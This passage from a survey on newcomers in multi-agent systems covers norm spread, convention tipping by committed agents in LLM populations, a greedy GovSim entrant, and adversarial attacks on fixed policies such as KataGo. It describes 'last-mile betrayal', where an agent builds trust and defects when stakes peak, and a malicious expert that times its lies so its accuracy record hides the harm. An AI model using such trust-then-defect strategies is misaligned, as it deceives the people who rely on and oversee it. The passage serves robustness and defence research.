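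Obligations did much worse than prohibitions. The group forgot all of them, even when agents lived for 600 steps. A novice could learn a prohibition from five others because it applied to everyone, but an obligation such as cleaning the river applied to one role, so a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from.

The agents also made the obligations harder to detect. Every ten steps, each agent chose at random which norms to follow, with the probability for each norm equal to its belief in that norm. If a cleaner believed in its duty with a probability of 0.8 and the job spanned two of these choices, it would stick to the job only 64% of the time. Observers then saw less cleaning, believed in the duty less, and cleaned less themselves.

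Novices copied whatever they could observe often enough, so a norm's survival was not a good guide to its value. In a separate experiment with fixed membership, fulfilling the duty to clean the river raised the group's reward considerably, while a prohibition on picking apples from sparse patches had little effect. In another, three learners that started without norms agreed on some, many of which served no purpose.

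The agents had a built-in preference for following norms and faced no punishment for breaking them. The experiments therefore show how knowledge of a norm can pass to newcomers, but not whether the norm would survive among agents that gain by breaking it. The learner also started with a list of 68 possible norms, so it could not discover any others.

### How many determined entrants does it take?

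A learner that treats everyone's behaviour as evidence can also learn from newcomers that ignore the existing convention. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 100 agents on a network. In each round, every agent played a game with a random neighbour, and each player chose *a*, *b* or *c*. Each earned 10 if both chose *a* or both chose *c*, and 7 if both chose *b*. Each lost 30 if one chose *a* and the other *c*, and earned nothing for any other mismatch. The agents belonged to clusters, each with a supervisor that collected their results and sent back advice.

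The group settled on option *a* by about step 190. Yang and colleagues then replaced 20 agents with agents that always chose option *c*. By about step 450, the whole group had switched to *c*.

The newcomers had an advantage because they took over the positions of the 20 best-connected agents. If agents were paired at random across the whole group, an incumbent would meet a newcomer about 20% of the time. It would still earn an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 by choosing *a*, against −22 by choosing *c*. But an incumbent whose neighbours were mostly newcomers would do better to switch to *c*, and its other neighbours would then have more reason to switch too.

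In a game with two actions, Yang and colleagues needed more than 50 fixed agents to make a takeover nearly certain. When they increased the number of actions, late newcomers failed to change the convention at all. Fewer fixed agents were enough if they were present from the start, before any convention had formed. The number needed depends on the game, the newcomers' positions and when they arrive.

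Ordinary fixed agents had less influence in a group with supervisors than in one without, because the supervisors' advice partly offset the influence of neighbours. But fixed agents that were themselves supervisors shifted the group faster.

Language-model agents can also change conventions under this kind of pressure. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; *Science Advances*, 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a list. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last few encounters but did not know that it belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 agreed on one of ten names, usually within 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

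With only two names, the letters Q and M, groups tended to settle on the same one even though a single agent with no memory showed no significant preference. Ashery and colleagues call the favoured name the strong convention and the other the weak one. They started groups in full agreement on one name and introduced committed agents that always used the other. The smallest numbers that overturned the convention were:

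| Model | Group size | To overturn the strong convention | To overturn the weak convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama-2-70b | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A simplified model shows why a few more committed agents can have a large effect. Suppose each agent uses the name that most of its last five partners used. With two committed agents in a group of 24, an ordinary agent meets one of them in 2/23 of its encounters. While all the other agents still use the old name, the chance that at least three of an ordinary agent's last five partners were committed is 0.6% with two committed agents and 7% with five. Each agent that switches then exposes others to the new name.

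The zero in the table means that Llama-3.1-70B groups abandoned the weak name without any committed agents. If newcomers had arrived just before, they might have seemed to cause the change. An experiment on entrants therefore needs a comparison run in which nobody enters.

Ashery and colleagues cite a tipping point of 25% from experiments with people, and of 10% to 40% from theoretical models. Their own results range from 0% to 67%, so no single tipping point applies to all language models. They ran each test ten times, or three times for Llama-3-70B, and all the language models they tested are now old. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and such a group may respond to pressure more uniformly than a mixed group would.

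The result also depends on the time limit. For most models, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if the change came within 30 rounds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates committed agents that move through a network, while ordinary agents stay in place and copy the majority of what they have seen around them. In many configurations the committed agents eventually converted everyone, so the main question was how long this took. Making the committed agents move faster shortened that time the most.

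The rules of this simulation favour the committed agents. Once everyone follows the new convention, nobody sees the old one again, so the change is permanent. The old convention can never win permanently, because the committed agents never give up the new one. A lasting takeover would be less certain in an open group, where later entrants might bring the old convention back and some incumbents might be as stubborn as the newcomers.

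### A greedy newcomer

A newcomer can also damage a convention without offering a new one. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but if less than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. Two other scenarios, about grazing and river pollution, use the same arithmetic.

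Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents run the resource for three months and then added a fifth, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no concern for the others. It had not seen the earlier months. They made five runs in each of the three scenarios, and compared them with runs in which five ordinary agents were present from the start:

| | Five ordinary agents | Greedy newcomer |
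|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted all 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average survival | 9.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Equality of total gains (100 means all equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

The first row shows that eight of 15 groups survived in one condition and five of 15 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The fall in equality is stronger evidence. The newcomer missed three months of fishing, but if monthly catches were equal, this would lower equality only to about 92 in a run of average length.

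Many of these groups may have had no stable convention to disrupt. Without a newcomer, GPT-4o kept the fishery going in all five runs, but the pasture in only one and the river in two. The newcomer also differed from the incumbents both in being greedy and in not knowing the group's history. A test with an uninformed but cooperative newcomer would separate these effects. The greedy newcomer, like the fee-collecting robot, is selfish but benign.

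An entrant's effect depends partly on the incumbents' convention, because a group can destroy its resource by keeping to a rule that worked until someone joined. Suppose four agents each catch 12 tons a month, which a full lake can sustain. In the newcomer's first month, the four take their 48 tons and the newcomer takes 30, so 22 tons remain and grow to 44. If the four then try to catch 12 tons each again, they empty the lake. If their convention had been to take no more than the lake can replace, the five would have limited the next month's catch to 22 tons in total, and the lake would have survived.

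In one successful run, the group influenced the newcomer instead. The newcomer took a large catch in its first month, and the other four talked it into taking less after that.

These are early results from a single model released in 2024. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the same basic design, in which all five agents run copies of one model. An entrant built on a different model from the incumbents would be a harder test. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim so that the agents write their own rules and can penalise large catches or expel a member. Self-government raised the share of groups that survived with all members by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no such advantage when there were too few fish to keep everyone alive. This result concerns self-government and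 does not show how groups would handle a greedy newcomer.

### Repairing a convention or wrecking it

The pressure that overturns a good convention can also replace a bad one. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work by Franks and colleagues in which a small number of fixed agents led a population to a high-quality convention, while malicious or faulty agents could spread a poor one. In the experiments with 100 agents and with language models, the old and new conventions gave agents equal rewards, so the takeovers left the group no better or worse off in the long run.

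Whether a better convention is harder to overturn depends on what happens when agents fail to coordinate. Suppose robots meet in random pairs and choose between the large fire and the small one, worth 10 and 3 as before. If the existing robots all go to the large fire, one of them gains by switching only when more than 70% of its partners are newcomers that always choose the small fire. If they all go to the small fire, the share of newcomers that always choose the large one need only exceed 30%.

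Now suppose a robot alone at the large fire suffers damage worth 20. Newcomers can then break the better convention once they exceed 23% of partners, because 10 × 0.77 − 20 × 0.23 is about 3. To replace the worse convention, they need to exceed 77%. The group now resists change most when it is stuck at the small fire, earning 3 instead of 10.

A test that only measures how many entrants a convention can withstand would therefore give the worse convention the higher score. A more useful test would compare the group's payoffs before and after the change, and include the losses during it. Even a switch between equally good conventions can cause losses. In the game with 100 agents, whenever an agent that still chose a met one that already chose c, both lost 30.

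## Why do adversarial entrants differ from benign ones?

The newcomers that overturned conventions in the last section followed fixed scripts, so an observant incumbent could have learned to predict them. An adversary can do more damage by learning how the incumbents behave and choosing its own behaviour accordingly.

### An average and a minimum

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists collaborative teammates among the key assumptions of ad hoc teamwork, and an adversarial entrant violates this assumption. Most research also assumes that all teammates share one reward, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026). Agents with different rewards are not necessarily adversaries, since two robots may be trying to put out different fires.

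Let $V(\pi, \theta)$ be the expected return of a learner with policy $\pi$ when it meets an entrant of type $\theta$. If benign entrants' types come from a distribution $D$, the learner's problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D}\left[V(\pi, \theta)\right] .$$

The learner may not know $D$, but its own choice of policy does not change it. An adversary instead picks a policy $\sigma$ in response to $\pi$, from the set $\Sigma$ of policies it is able to carry out. The learner's problem is then

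$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} V(\pi, \sigma) .$$

Suppose two roads lead to a fire, and the robots earn 10 if the road they take is clear. Landslides block the north road on 70% of days and the south road on the rest. The robots should always go south, which earns 7 on average. Now suppose that a saboteur blocks one road each day and knows the robots' rule. It will block the south road every time, and the robots will earn nothing. If they toss a coin each morning and the saboteur can't see the result, they earn an average of 5 whichever road it blocks. No policy guarantees a higher average against the saboteur, but against landslides, tossing a coin earns 2 less per day on average than always going south.

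If both sides keep adjusting to each other, the learner aims for an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, the equilibrium return equals the best guaranteed return, so the coin toss solves both problems. The two returns can differ if the adversary has other aims. For example, a saboteur that also wants to save fuel may leave a distant road alone, and robots that plan for the worst case will then be more cautious than necessary.

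Incumbents usually have to prepare for both kinds of entrant without knowing which has arrived. If a share $q_\pi$ of entrants is adversarial when the incumbents use policy $\pi$, they should maximise

$$(1 - q_\pi)\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D}\left[V(\pi, \theta)\right] + q_\pi \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} V(\pi, \sigma) .$$

The share $q_\pi$ is part of the distribution of adversarial entrants that Fujimoto and colleagues asked for. They did not mention that $q_\pi$ may depend on the incumbents' policy, and this dependence can matter more than the current value of $q_\pi$.

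### Adversaries that choose when to enter

Suppose the incumbents can choose between two plans. Under the open plan they share their maps and refill point with every entrant, and under the guarded plan they keep both to themselves. The plans pay as follows:

| | Benign entrant | Adversarial entrant | Average if 2% are adversaries | Average if 25% are adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open plan | 10 | −20 | 9.4 | 2.5 |
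| Guarded plan | 6 | 4 | 5.96 | 5.5 |

At a fixed adversary rate $q$, the open plan yields $10 - 30q$ and the guarded plan yields $6 - 2q$. Their yields are equal at $q = 1/7$, or about 14%.

The incumbents have always used the guarded plan, and only 2% of their entrants have been adversaries because a guarded team is hardly worth attacking. When they switch to the open plan, adversaries make up 25% of entrants. From their earlier data, the incumbents predict an average of 9.4 under the open plan, but the actual average is 2.5, less than half their previous average.

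If none of 100 independent entrants is an adversary, the incumbents can be 95% confident that the rate of adversaries is below 3%. If none of 10,000 is, the limit falls to 0.03%. Both limits apply only to the plan in use when those entrants arrived, so more data of the same kind would not have helped the incumbents estimate the rate under a different plan.

A small trial can also mislead the incumbents. Suppose they use the open plan with one entrant in 20, and the adversary rate rises linearly with the plan's use, from 2% when they never use it to 25% when they always do. During the trial the rate is only about 3.2%, so the open plan averages 9.1 and looks like a success. The incumbents would do best to use the open plan with about 23% of entrants. This gives an overall average of 6.3, more than either plan alone, provided that adversaries can't tell in advance which plan they will meet.

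Benign entrants choose where to go too. Ride-hailing drivers, for instance, move to neighbourhoods with little competition. Their moves can also make old data misleading, but unlike adversarial entrants, the drivers are not looking for the place where their arrival does the most harm.

An adversary can also choose its timing. Suppose the incumbents' tanks are nearly empty on one day in 20, and the team loses 20 if an entrant sprays the wrong hillside on such a day and nothing if it does so on any other day. A clumsy robot that arrives on a random day and sprays the wrong hillside causes an average loss of 1, while a saboteur that waits until the tanks are nearly empty causes a loss of 20 with the same action.

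### Harm that waits for trust

Robot 1 initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to an entrant being a saboteur. Helpers go to the large fire 90% of the time, and robot 1 assumes that saboteurs do so 10% of the time. After the entrant has gone to the large fire five times in a row, Bayes' rule gives a probability below two in a million that it is a saboteur. But if saboteurs copy helpers exactly until the sixth fire, the five visits carry no information about whether the entrant is a saboteur, and the correct probability is still 0.1.

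Some models don't allow an agent's policy to change during an episode. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one from 2021, the hidden parameter Markov decision process, in which teammates' policies vary only between episodes.

However, a saboteur has to help the team while it pretends to be benign. With the entrant's help, robot 1 earns 10 at the large fire instead of 3 at the small one, so the team gains 35 over five visits. If the saboteur then does 20 in damage, the team is still 15 better off than if the saboteur had never joined. Delaying harm works only if the stakes rise enough for the later damage to outweigh the earlier help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this strategy "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest.

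An adversary can betray a system more than once. In *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) studied a system that predicts a yes-or-no outcome each round from the advice of two experts. The prediction is the average of their answers, weighted by their credibility, and the loss is the prediction's distance from the true outcome. After each round, the system multiplies the weight of any expert that was wrong by a fixed factor. One expert is honest and is right with probability $\mu$, while the other is malicious and knows the outcome in advance.

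Suppose $\mu = 0.8$, the factor is 1/2, and the experts start with equal weights. If the malicious expert always lies, its share of the weight falls each time the honest expert is right, from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. Over 1,000 rounds, the honest expert's mistakes add about 200 to the system's loss, while the malicious expert adds only 1.3.

The malicious expert can do better with a simple rule:

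1. While its share is 1/2, it tells the truth. When the honest expert eventually makes a mistake, the malicious expert's share rises to 2/3.
2. While its share is 2/3, it lies. When the honest expert is right, the share falls back to 1/2, and the cycle starts again.

The system now loses about 227 over 1,000 rounds, so the malicious expert adds about 27. That expert is still right in 80% of rounds, as often as the honest expert. Its accuracy record would not reveal the harm, which comes from lying when its advice most affects the system's prediction.

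Etesami and colleagues proved that a malicious expert that must fix all its answers in advance can do little more harm than by lying every time. An expert that adapts its answers to its current credibility does more harm, and in their simulations the gap grew with the number of rounds. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, 2020) showed that the best adaptive adversary keeps the long-run average loss per round above $1 - \mu$ but no higher than $1 - \mu^2$. In this example, the average loss is between 0.2 and 0.36.

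Learners can limit some delayed attacks. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) tested an agent that learns how far to trust its partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Against an opponent that cooperated at first and defected later, the agent lost some rounds and then stopped cooperating. But this opponent switched only once and never reacted to the loss of trust. An opponent like the malicious expert would have responded by cooperating again for a while.

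A betrayal can also make the remaining agents less cooperative with one another. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), groups of language models played a game in which one agent signalled that it would cooperate and then defected. Agents built on Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped cooperating for the rest of the trial after the first betrayal, whereas those built on Qwen and Llama usually did not.

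### Strong on average, weak against an adversary

Experiments with simulated robots gave an early demonstration that an adversary differs from an unfamiliar opponent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked policies that had learned two-player games through self-play, in which an agent trains against versions of itself and its opponents. The attacker could not see inside the victim's network, but it could play against the victim as often as it liked, and the victim did not change. A fixed victim's responses become part of the environment:

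$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s) ,$$

where $a_\alpha$ and $a_\nu$ are the actions of the attacker and the victim, $\pi_\nu$ is the victim's policy, and $T$ gives the next state. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which standard methods such as PPO can solve.

In one game, a humanoid robot has to run past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while an adversarial blocker won 86% after less than 3% as much training as the runner. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions that made the runner fall over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of episodes against the adversarial blocker but did worse against the normal one.

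Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, even though the runner had not trained against them either. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was almost harmless in this game, so the damage came from choosing the behaviour to suit the victim. In a penalty shootout, however, random and motionless opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of episodes. In a sumo game between humanoids, the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two of three victims, and it performed poorly when the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies.

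Even systems much stronger than these imperfect players can be vulnerable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Although the adversary loses to amateurs, it beat KataGo by luring the program into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

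An average win rate can almost completely hide such a weakness. If one opponent in 1,000 used this attack and KataGo beat all the others, it would still win 99.9% of its games. The relevant measure is exploitability, which is how much more a best response wins than it would if both sides played perfectly. No number of wins over ordinary opponents sets an upper limit on exploitability, and a trained adversary sets only a lower limit, since a better adversary may exist. If perfect play gives each side half the wins, an adversary that wins 97% of its games shows that exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

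KataGo's developer and other researchers then tried to remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the defended versions. The table includes the original result for comparison. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and more search makes it stronger.

| Version of KataGo | Visits | Win rate of the adversary trained against it |
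|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on positions from known attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, another adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences worked well against the attacks they were designed for. The original adversary never beat the first kind of defence, and the version with nine rounds of training lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had already met. That would have been a success if future opponents were a random sample of past ones. But the adversary that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, and most of the reliable new attacks still used a ring of stones. Changing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

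The defences gave partial protection, since the later versions were harder to beat when they searched deeply. These results all concern programs from 2024 or earlier and come from two-player games that no new player joins midway. They therefore show how well an attacker can adapt to a fixed policy, but not how an attacker would behave as an entrant.

### Attackers outside the contest

In those games the adversary was the victim's direct opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether neutral agents, which take no part in the victims' task, can do similar damage. It assumes an open environment, such as a road, where an attacker can add neutral agents at any time. These agents affect the victims only through their shared surroundings.

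An attacker of this kind usually can't see the victims' rewards. Peng and colleagues therefore rewarded the neutral agents for signs of failure, namely damage to the victims and delays to their task. A network with a memory estimated this reward from the part of the environment that the neutral agents could see. The victims' policies stayed fixed. Their win rates in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator were:

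| Victims' task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

A defender that watches only its opponents and teammates would miss the attackers in this study, which makes it harder to decide which entrants deserve attention. The table does not separate the effect of hostile behaviour from that of having extra units in the way. Adding neutral agents that move at random would provide that comparison, as the random blockers did in the robot games.

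Peng and colleagues also retrained one team of victims against its attackers. The team's win rate rose from 0% to 80% under attack, but fell from 95% to 35% without an attack. On these figures, retraining raises the overall win rate only if attackers are present in more than 43% of games. A defence called PATROL did better in the game of one marine against one, where the victim won 82% of games under attack and 98% without. After the attackers retrained in a modified set-up, the victim's win rate under attack fell to 38%.

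### Incompetence can be just as harmful

An agent that isn't trying to cause harm can do nearly as much damage as an adversarial one. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) took control of one unit in a StarCraft II team of five in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The team normally won 99.8% of games. It won 3.4% when the unit chose its actions at random, and none when the unit followed a policy trained to minimise the team's reward. The average reward fell from 20 to 11.1 with random actions and to 9.4 with the trained policy, so the drop from random actions was 84% as large.

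The trained unit typically hid until its team was nearly beaten and then walked into the enemy. Much of the harm in both cases may have come from leaving four units to do the work of five. Peng and colleagues raise the same objection to another attack on a teammate, and report that one randomly acting teammate severely increased failures in their experiments. Few real entrants perform as badly as a random agent, but a robot from another maker with a badly wrong model of the task might come close.

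A saboteur may achieve little. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models ranked items by their usefulness for survival. One member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the result, but the teams did only slightly worse. The paper suggests that discussion diluted the bad advice, just as it diluted the advice of experts. By contrast, *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) found that a single agent could stall a group that was trying to schedule a meeting by replying promptly with excuses.

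The tasks probably explain the difference. A team can outvote one member when it ranks items, but a meeting needs everyone's agreement, so each participant has something like a veto. The saboteur in the ranking task also had a fixed, extreme ranking to promote. A saboteur that had learned how the team reaches agreement might have proposed a moderately wrong ranking instead.

### What an adversary needs

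The most damaging attacks rely on access that an entrant may not have. Gleave and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, let the attacker practise without limit against an unchanging victim. Peng and colleagues report that their method needed 2 million training episodes in a game of eight marines against eight, compared with 18 million for a more traditional reward. A squad that visits a fire line once could not practise like this unless its owner had a copy of the incumbents' policies.

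The harm a malicious entrant can do also depends on what it knows about the task. Etesami and colleagues show that a malicious expert with no information about the true outcomes can do no better than toss a coin each round. If the honest expert is right more than half the time, the coin-tossing expert gradually loses influence.

Keeping a policy secret is only a partial defence. The Go attack also worked on other strong programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided. Practice is less useful to an attacker when the incumbents keep learning, because their policies change. But Gleave and colleagues note that operators of safety-critical systems commonly test a policy and then freeze it.

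Planning for the worst case lowers the expected payoff if adversaries are rare or weak. In the earlier example, the guarded plan has the better minimum, 4 against −20, so a worst-case learner chooses it even if no adversary ever comes. If 1% of entrants are adversarial under either plan, this choice lowers the expected payoff by about 3.7 per entrant. The minimum can also be too pessimistic if the modeller includes opponents in $\Sigma$ that do not exist.

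The incumbents could instead judge each plan by its worst case over a plausible range of adversary rates. If they have good reason to think that adversaries will never exceed 10% of entrants under either plan, the open plan yields at least 7 and the guarded plan at most 6, so they should choose the open plan. If the rate could reach 20%, the open plan might yield only 4, and the guarded plan has the better guarantee. The evidence for this limit has to cover how adversaries would respond to the open plan, so past rates under the guarded plan are not enough.

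### When the distinction makes no practical difference

If an adversary's behaviour and arrival do not depend on the incumbents, the learner can treat it as another type in $D$. For example, the learner can average over a saboteur that always blocks the north road and arrives on one day in ten, as it does over landslides. The attackers in the FortAttack game were adversaries of this kind, which is why a method designed for benign teammates could learn to deal with them.

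The distinction also matters little if the same plan is best for both kinds of entrant, or if the entrant can do so little that its worst mistake does as much harm as its worst attack. In an emergency, the incumbents may not need to know the motive. If a robot keeps draining the others' tanks, they have to remove it, whether it has a faulty valve or was ordered to drain them.

The motive matters again in deciding what to do next. If a faulty valve was the problem, a mechanic can replace it and the robot can return to work. If the robot was a saboteur, its owner may send another that behaves differently. The motive can also matter while a fire is still burning. If a clumsy robot leaves a fire half extinguished, an incumbent can reasonably stay behind to finish the job, but a saboteur might leave the same fire burning to keep the incumbent away from a larger one.

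## What makes a set of adversaries diverse?

A team can train against only some of the adversaries it might meet, so those few should prepare it for as many of the others as possible. Fujimoto and colleagues ask for an account of the adversaries' diversity but don't define it, and the word has at least four meanings. Saboteurs on the fire line might differ in:

- their actions, if one parks a truck across the north road and another fells a tree over it;
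- their goals, if one wants the forest to burn and another only wants to delay the robots until a rival firm's squad arrives;
- their abilities or knowledge, if one can jam radios and another knows when the robots refill;
- the best responses they require, if one blocks the north road and another the south road.

The truck and the tree involve different actions, but the robots should take the south road in both cases. Blocking the north road and blocking the south road look alike but require opposite responses. Adversaries with different goals may also act alike at first. Both saboteurs in the second example might start by blocking a road, but once the rival squad has arrived, only one has a reason to continue.

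New abilities can make old training partners obsolete, however varied their behaviour was. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) starts with a network defender trained against two kinds of attacker, then gives attackers two new actions, starting and stopping a flood of traffic to a machine. The aim is a defender that also withstands the best attacker in the extended game. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) instead assigns variety in advance, with five attackers on a self-driving system that specialise in perception, failsafes, planning, control and chains of several attacks.

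### Choosing two adversaries out of three

Suppose a team has three possible responses and may meet any of three adversaries. Its payoffs are:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| r2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| r3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

If the team trains on a1 and a2, it will choose r1, whether it maximises its average or its lowest payoff, and will then earn 0 against a3. If it instead trains on a1 and a3 and picks the single response with the highest guaranteed payoff, it will choose r3, which guarantees 4 against these two, compared with 0 for r1 and 2 for r2. Since r3 also earns 5 against a2, the team earns at least 4 against all three adversaries, although it never trained on a2.

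The pair a1 and a3 is more useful than the pair a1 and a2, because r1 is the best response to both a1 and a2, while r2 is the best response to a3. But a list of best responses isn't enough to choose a policy, since it would omit r3, which is not the best response to any of the three adversaries.

Training on all three can be worse than training on a1 and a3. If the team maximises its average over the three, r1 earns 5, r2 earns 3 and r3 earns about 4.7, so the team chooses r1 and again earns 0 against a3. This happens because a1 and a2 both favour r1 and together have two thirds of the weight. If they shared half the weight and a3 had the other half, r3 would have the highest average, 4.5.

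A team that can recognise its adversary early can respond differently to different adversaries. After training on a1 and a3, it could use r1 against a1 and r2 against a3. If it also treated a2 like a1, it would earn 8, 7 and 6. But a3 would gain by imitating a1 until the team had committed to r1.

### Measuring behaviour and best responses

A common measure of differences in behaviour is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If attacker $j$ takes action $x$ in state $s$ with probability $v_j(x \mid s)$, and $\bar v$ is the average of the $n$ attackers' policies, the divergence in that state is

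$$\mathrm{JSD}(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_x v_j(x \mid s) \ln \frac{v_j(x \mid s)}{\bar v(x \mid s)} .$$

The divergence among $n$ attackers is zero if they all behave alike and at most $\ln n$. Suppose two saboteurs each choose which of two robots to obstruct. If one always picks robot 1 and the other always picks robot 2, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the maximum for two attackers. If one picks robot 1 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. But a saboteur that always parks a truck and one that always fells a tree also have a divergence of 0.69, even when the robots should respond to both in the same way.

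Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call such differences superficial. Their measure uses a table of returns instead of actions. Let $C_{jk}$ be the return when teammate $j$ works with the best response to teammate $k$. Best-response diversity is then

$$\mathrm{BRDiv} = \sum_j C_{jj} + 2 \sum_{j \ne k} \left(C_{jj} - C_{jk}\right) .$$

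The first part is large if each teammate does well with its own best response, and the second is large if each teammate does badly with the best responses to the others. The paper writes the second part as two sums, which are always equal.

The same formula applies to the three adversaries. For a1 and a2, the first part is 8 + 7 = 15 and the second is zero, because r1 is the best response to both. For a1 and a3, the first part is 8 + 6 = 14. The team gets 6 less if it uses r2 against a1, and also 6 less if it uses r1 against a3, so the second part is 2 × 12 = 24 and the total is 38.

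The first part is poorly suited to adversaries. Rahman and colleagues want it to exclude teammates that always bring low returns, since an agent that seeks reward has no reason to behave that way, but an adversary does. If the formula were used unchanged to select adversaries, it would favour those that the team can handle easily once it knows the right response.

### Populations of adversaries

Researchers usually get several adversaries by training them alongside the learner. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) did this for simulated robots, with adversaries that add small disturbances to the robots' movements. They illustrate the problem of training against only one adversary with a robot that walks east while the adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it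 may fall over when the wind stops or turns. A second adversary can exploit this habit by blowing from the south.

Their method trains $n$ adversaries and picks one at random for each episode:

$$\max_\theta \min_{\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,\, a_t + \alpha\, \bar a_t^i)\right] .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the robot's policy and $\phi_i$ for adversary $i$'s, $a_t$ and $\bar a_t^i$ are their actions, and $\alpha$ limits the disturbance. The objective does not require the adversaries to differ. They start from different random networks, and Vinitsky and colleagues expect them to spread out as the robot learns to resist each one.

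To test this, they paired robots with adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against their own and very badly against the others, while robots trained with three generally coped with all of them. Vinitsky and colleagues also removed the adversaries and changed the friction on parts of the robots' bodies. The average rewards were:

| Robot | No adversary in training | One | Three | Five |
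|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

A population of adversaries helped most on Hopper and made little difference on Ant. On Hopper, the researchers tried up to eleven adversaries, and results stopped improving after about three. They kept total training fixed, so each adversary in a larger population trained less, but they did not establish that this was the cause.

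Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, added an explicit reward for diversity. Their method, ROMANCE, trains a cooperative team in StarCraft II. An attacker can take over a unit's action a limited number of times per episode and force it to do what the unit itself rates worst. The attacker therefore only has to learn whom to attack and when. The attackers minimise

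$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} L_j - \alpha\, \overline{\mathrm{JSD}} ,$$

where $L_j$ is the error in attacker $j$'s estimates of how much each attack would hurt the team, $\overline{\mathrm{JSD}}$ is the average divergence over the states in which they attack, and $\alpha$ now sets the weight on diversity.

ROMANCE also keeps an archive so that the team doesn't forget earlier attacks. The program adds a new attacker if it differs enough from the most similar one in the archive. Otherwise it keeps one of the two at random, and when the archive is full it deletes the oldest. The team trains against attackers from this archive, with the more harmful ones more likely to be selected. In one scenario with up to eight attacks per episode, the win rates were:

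| Training | No attacks | Random attacks | Unseen trained attackers |
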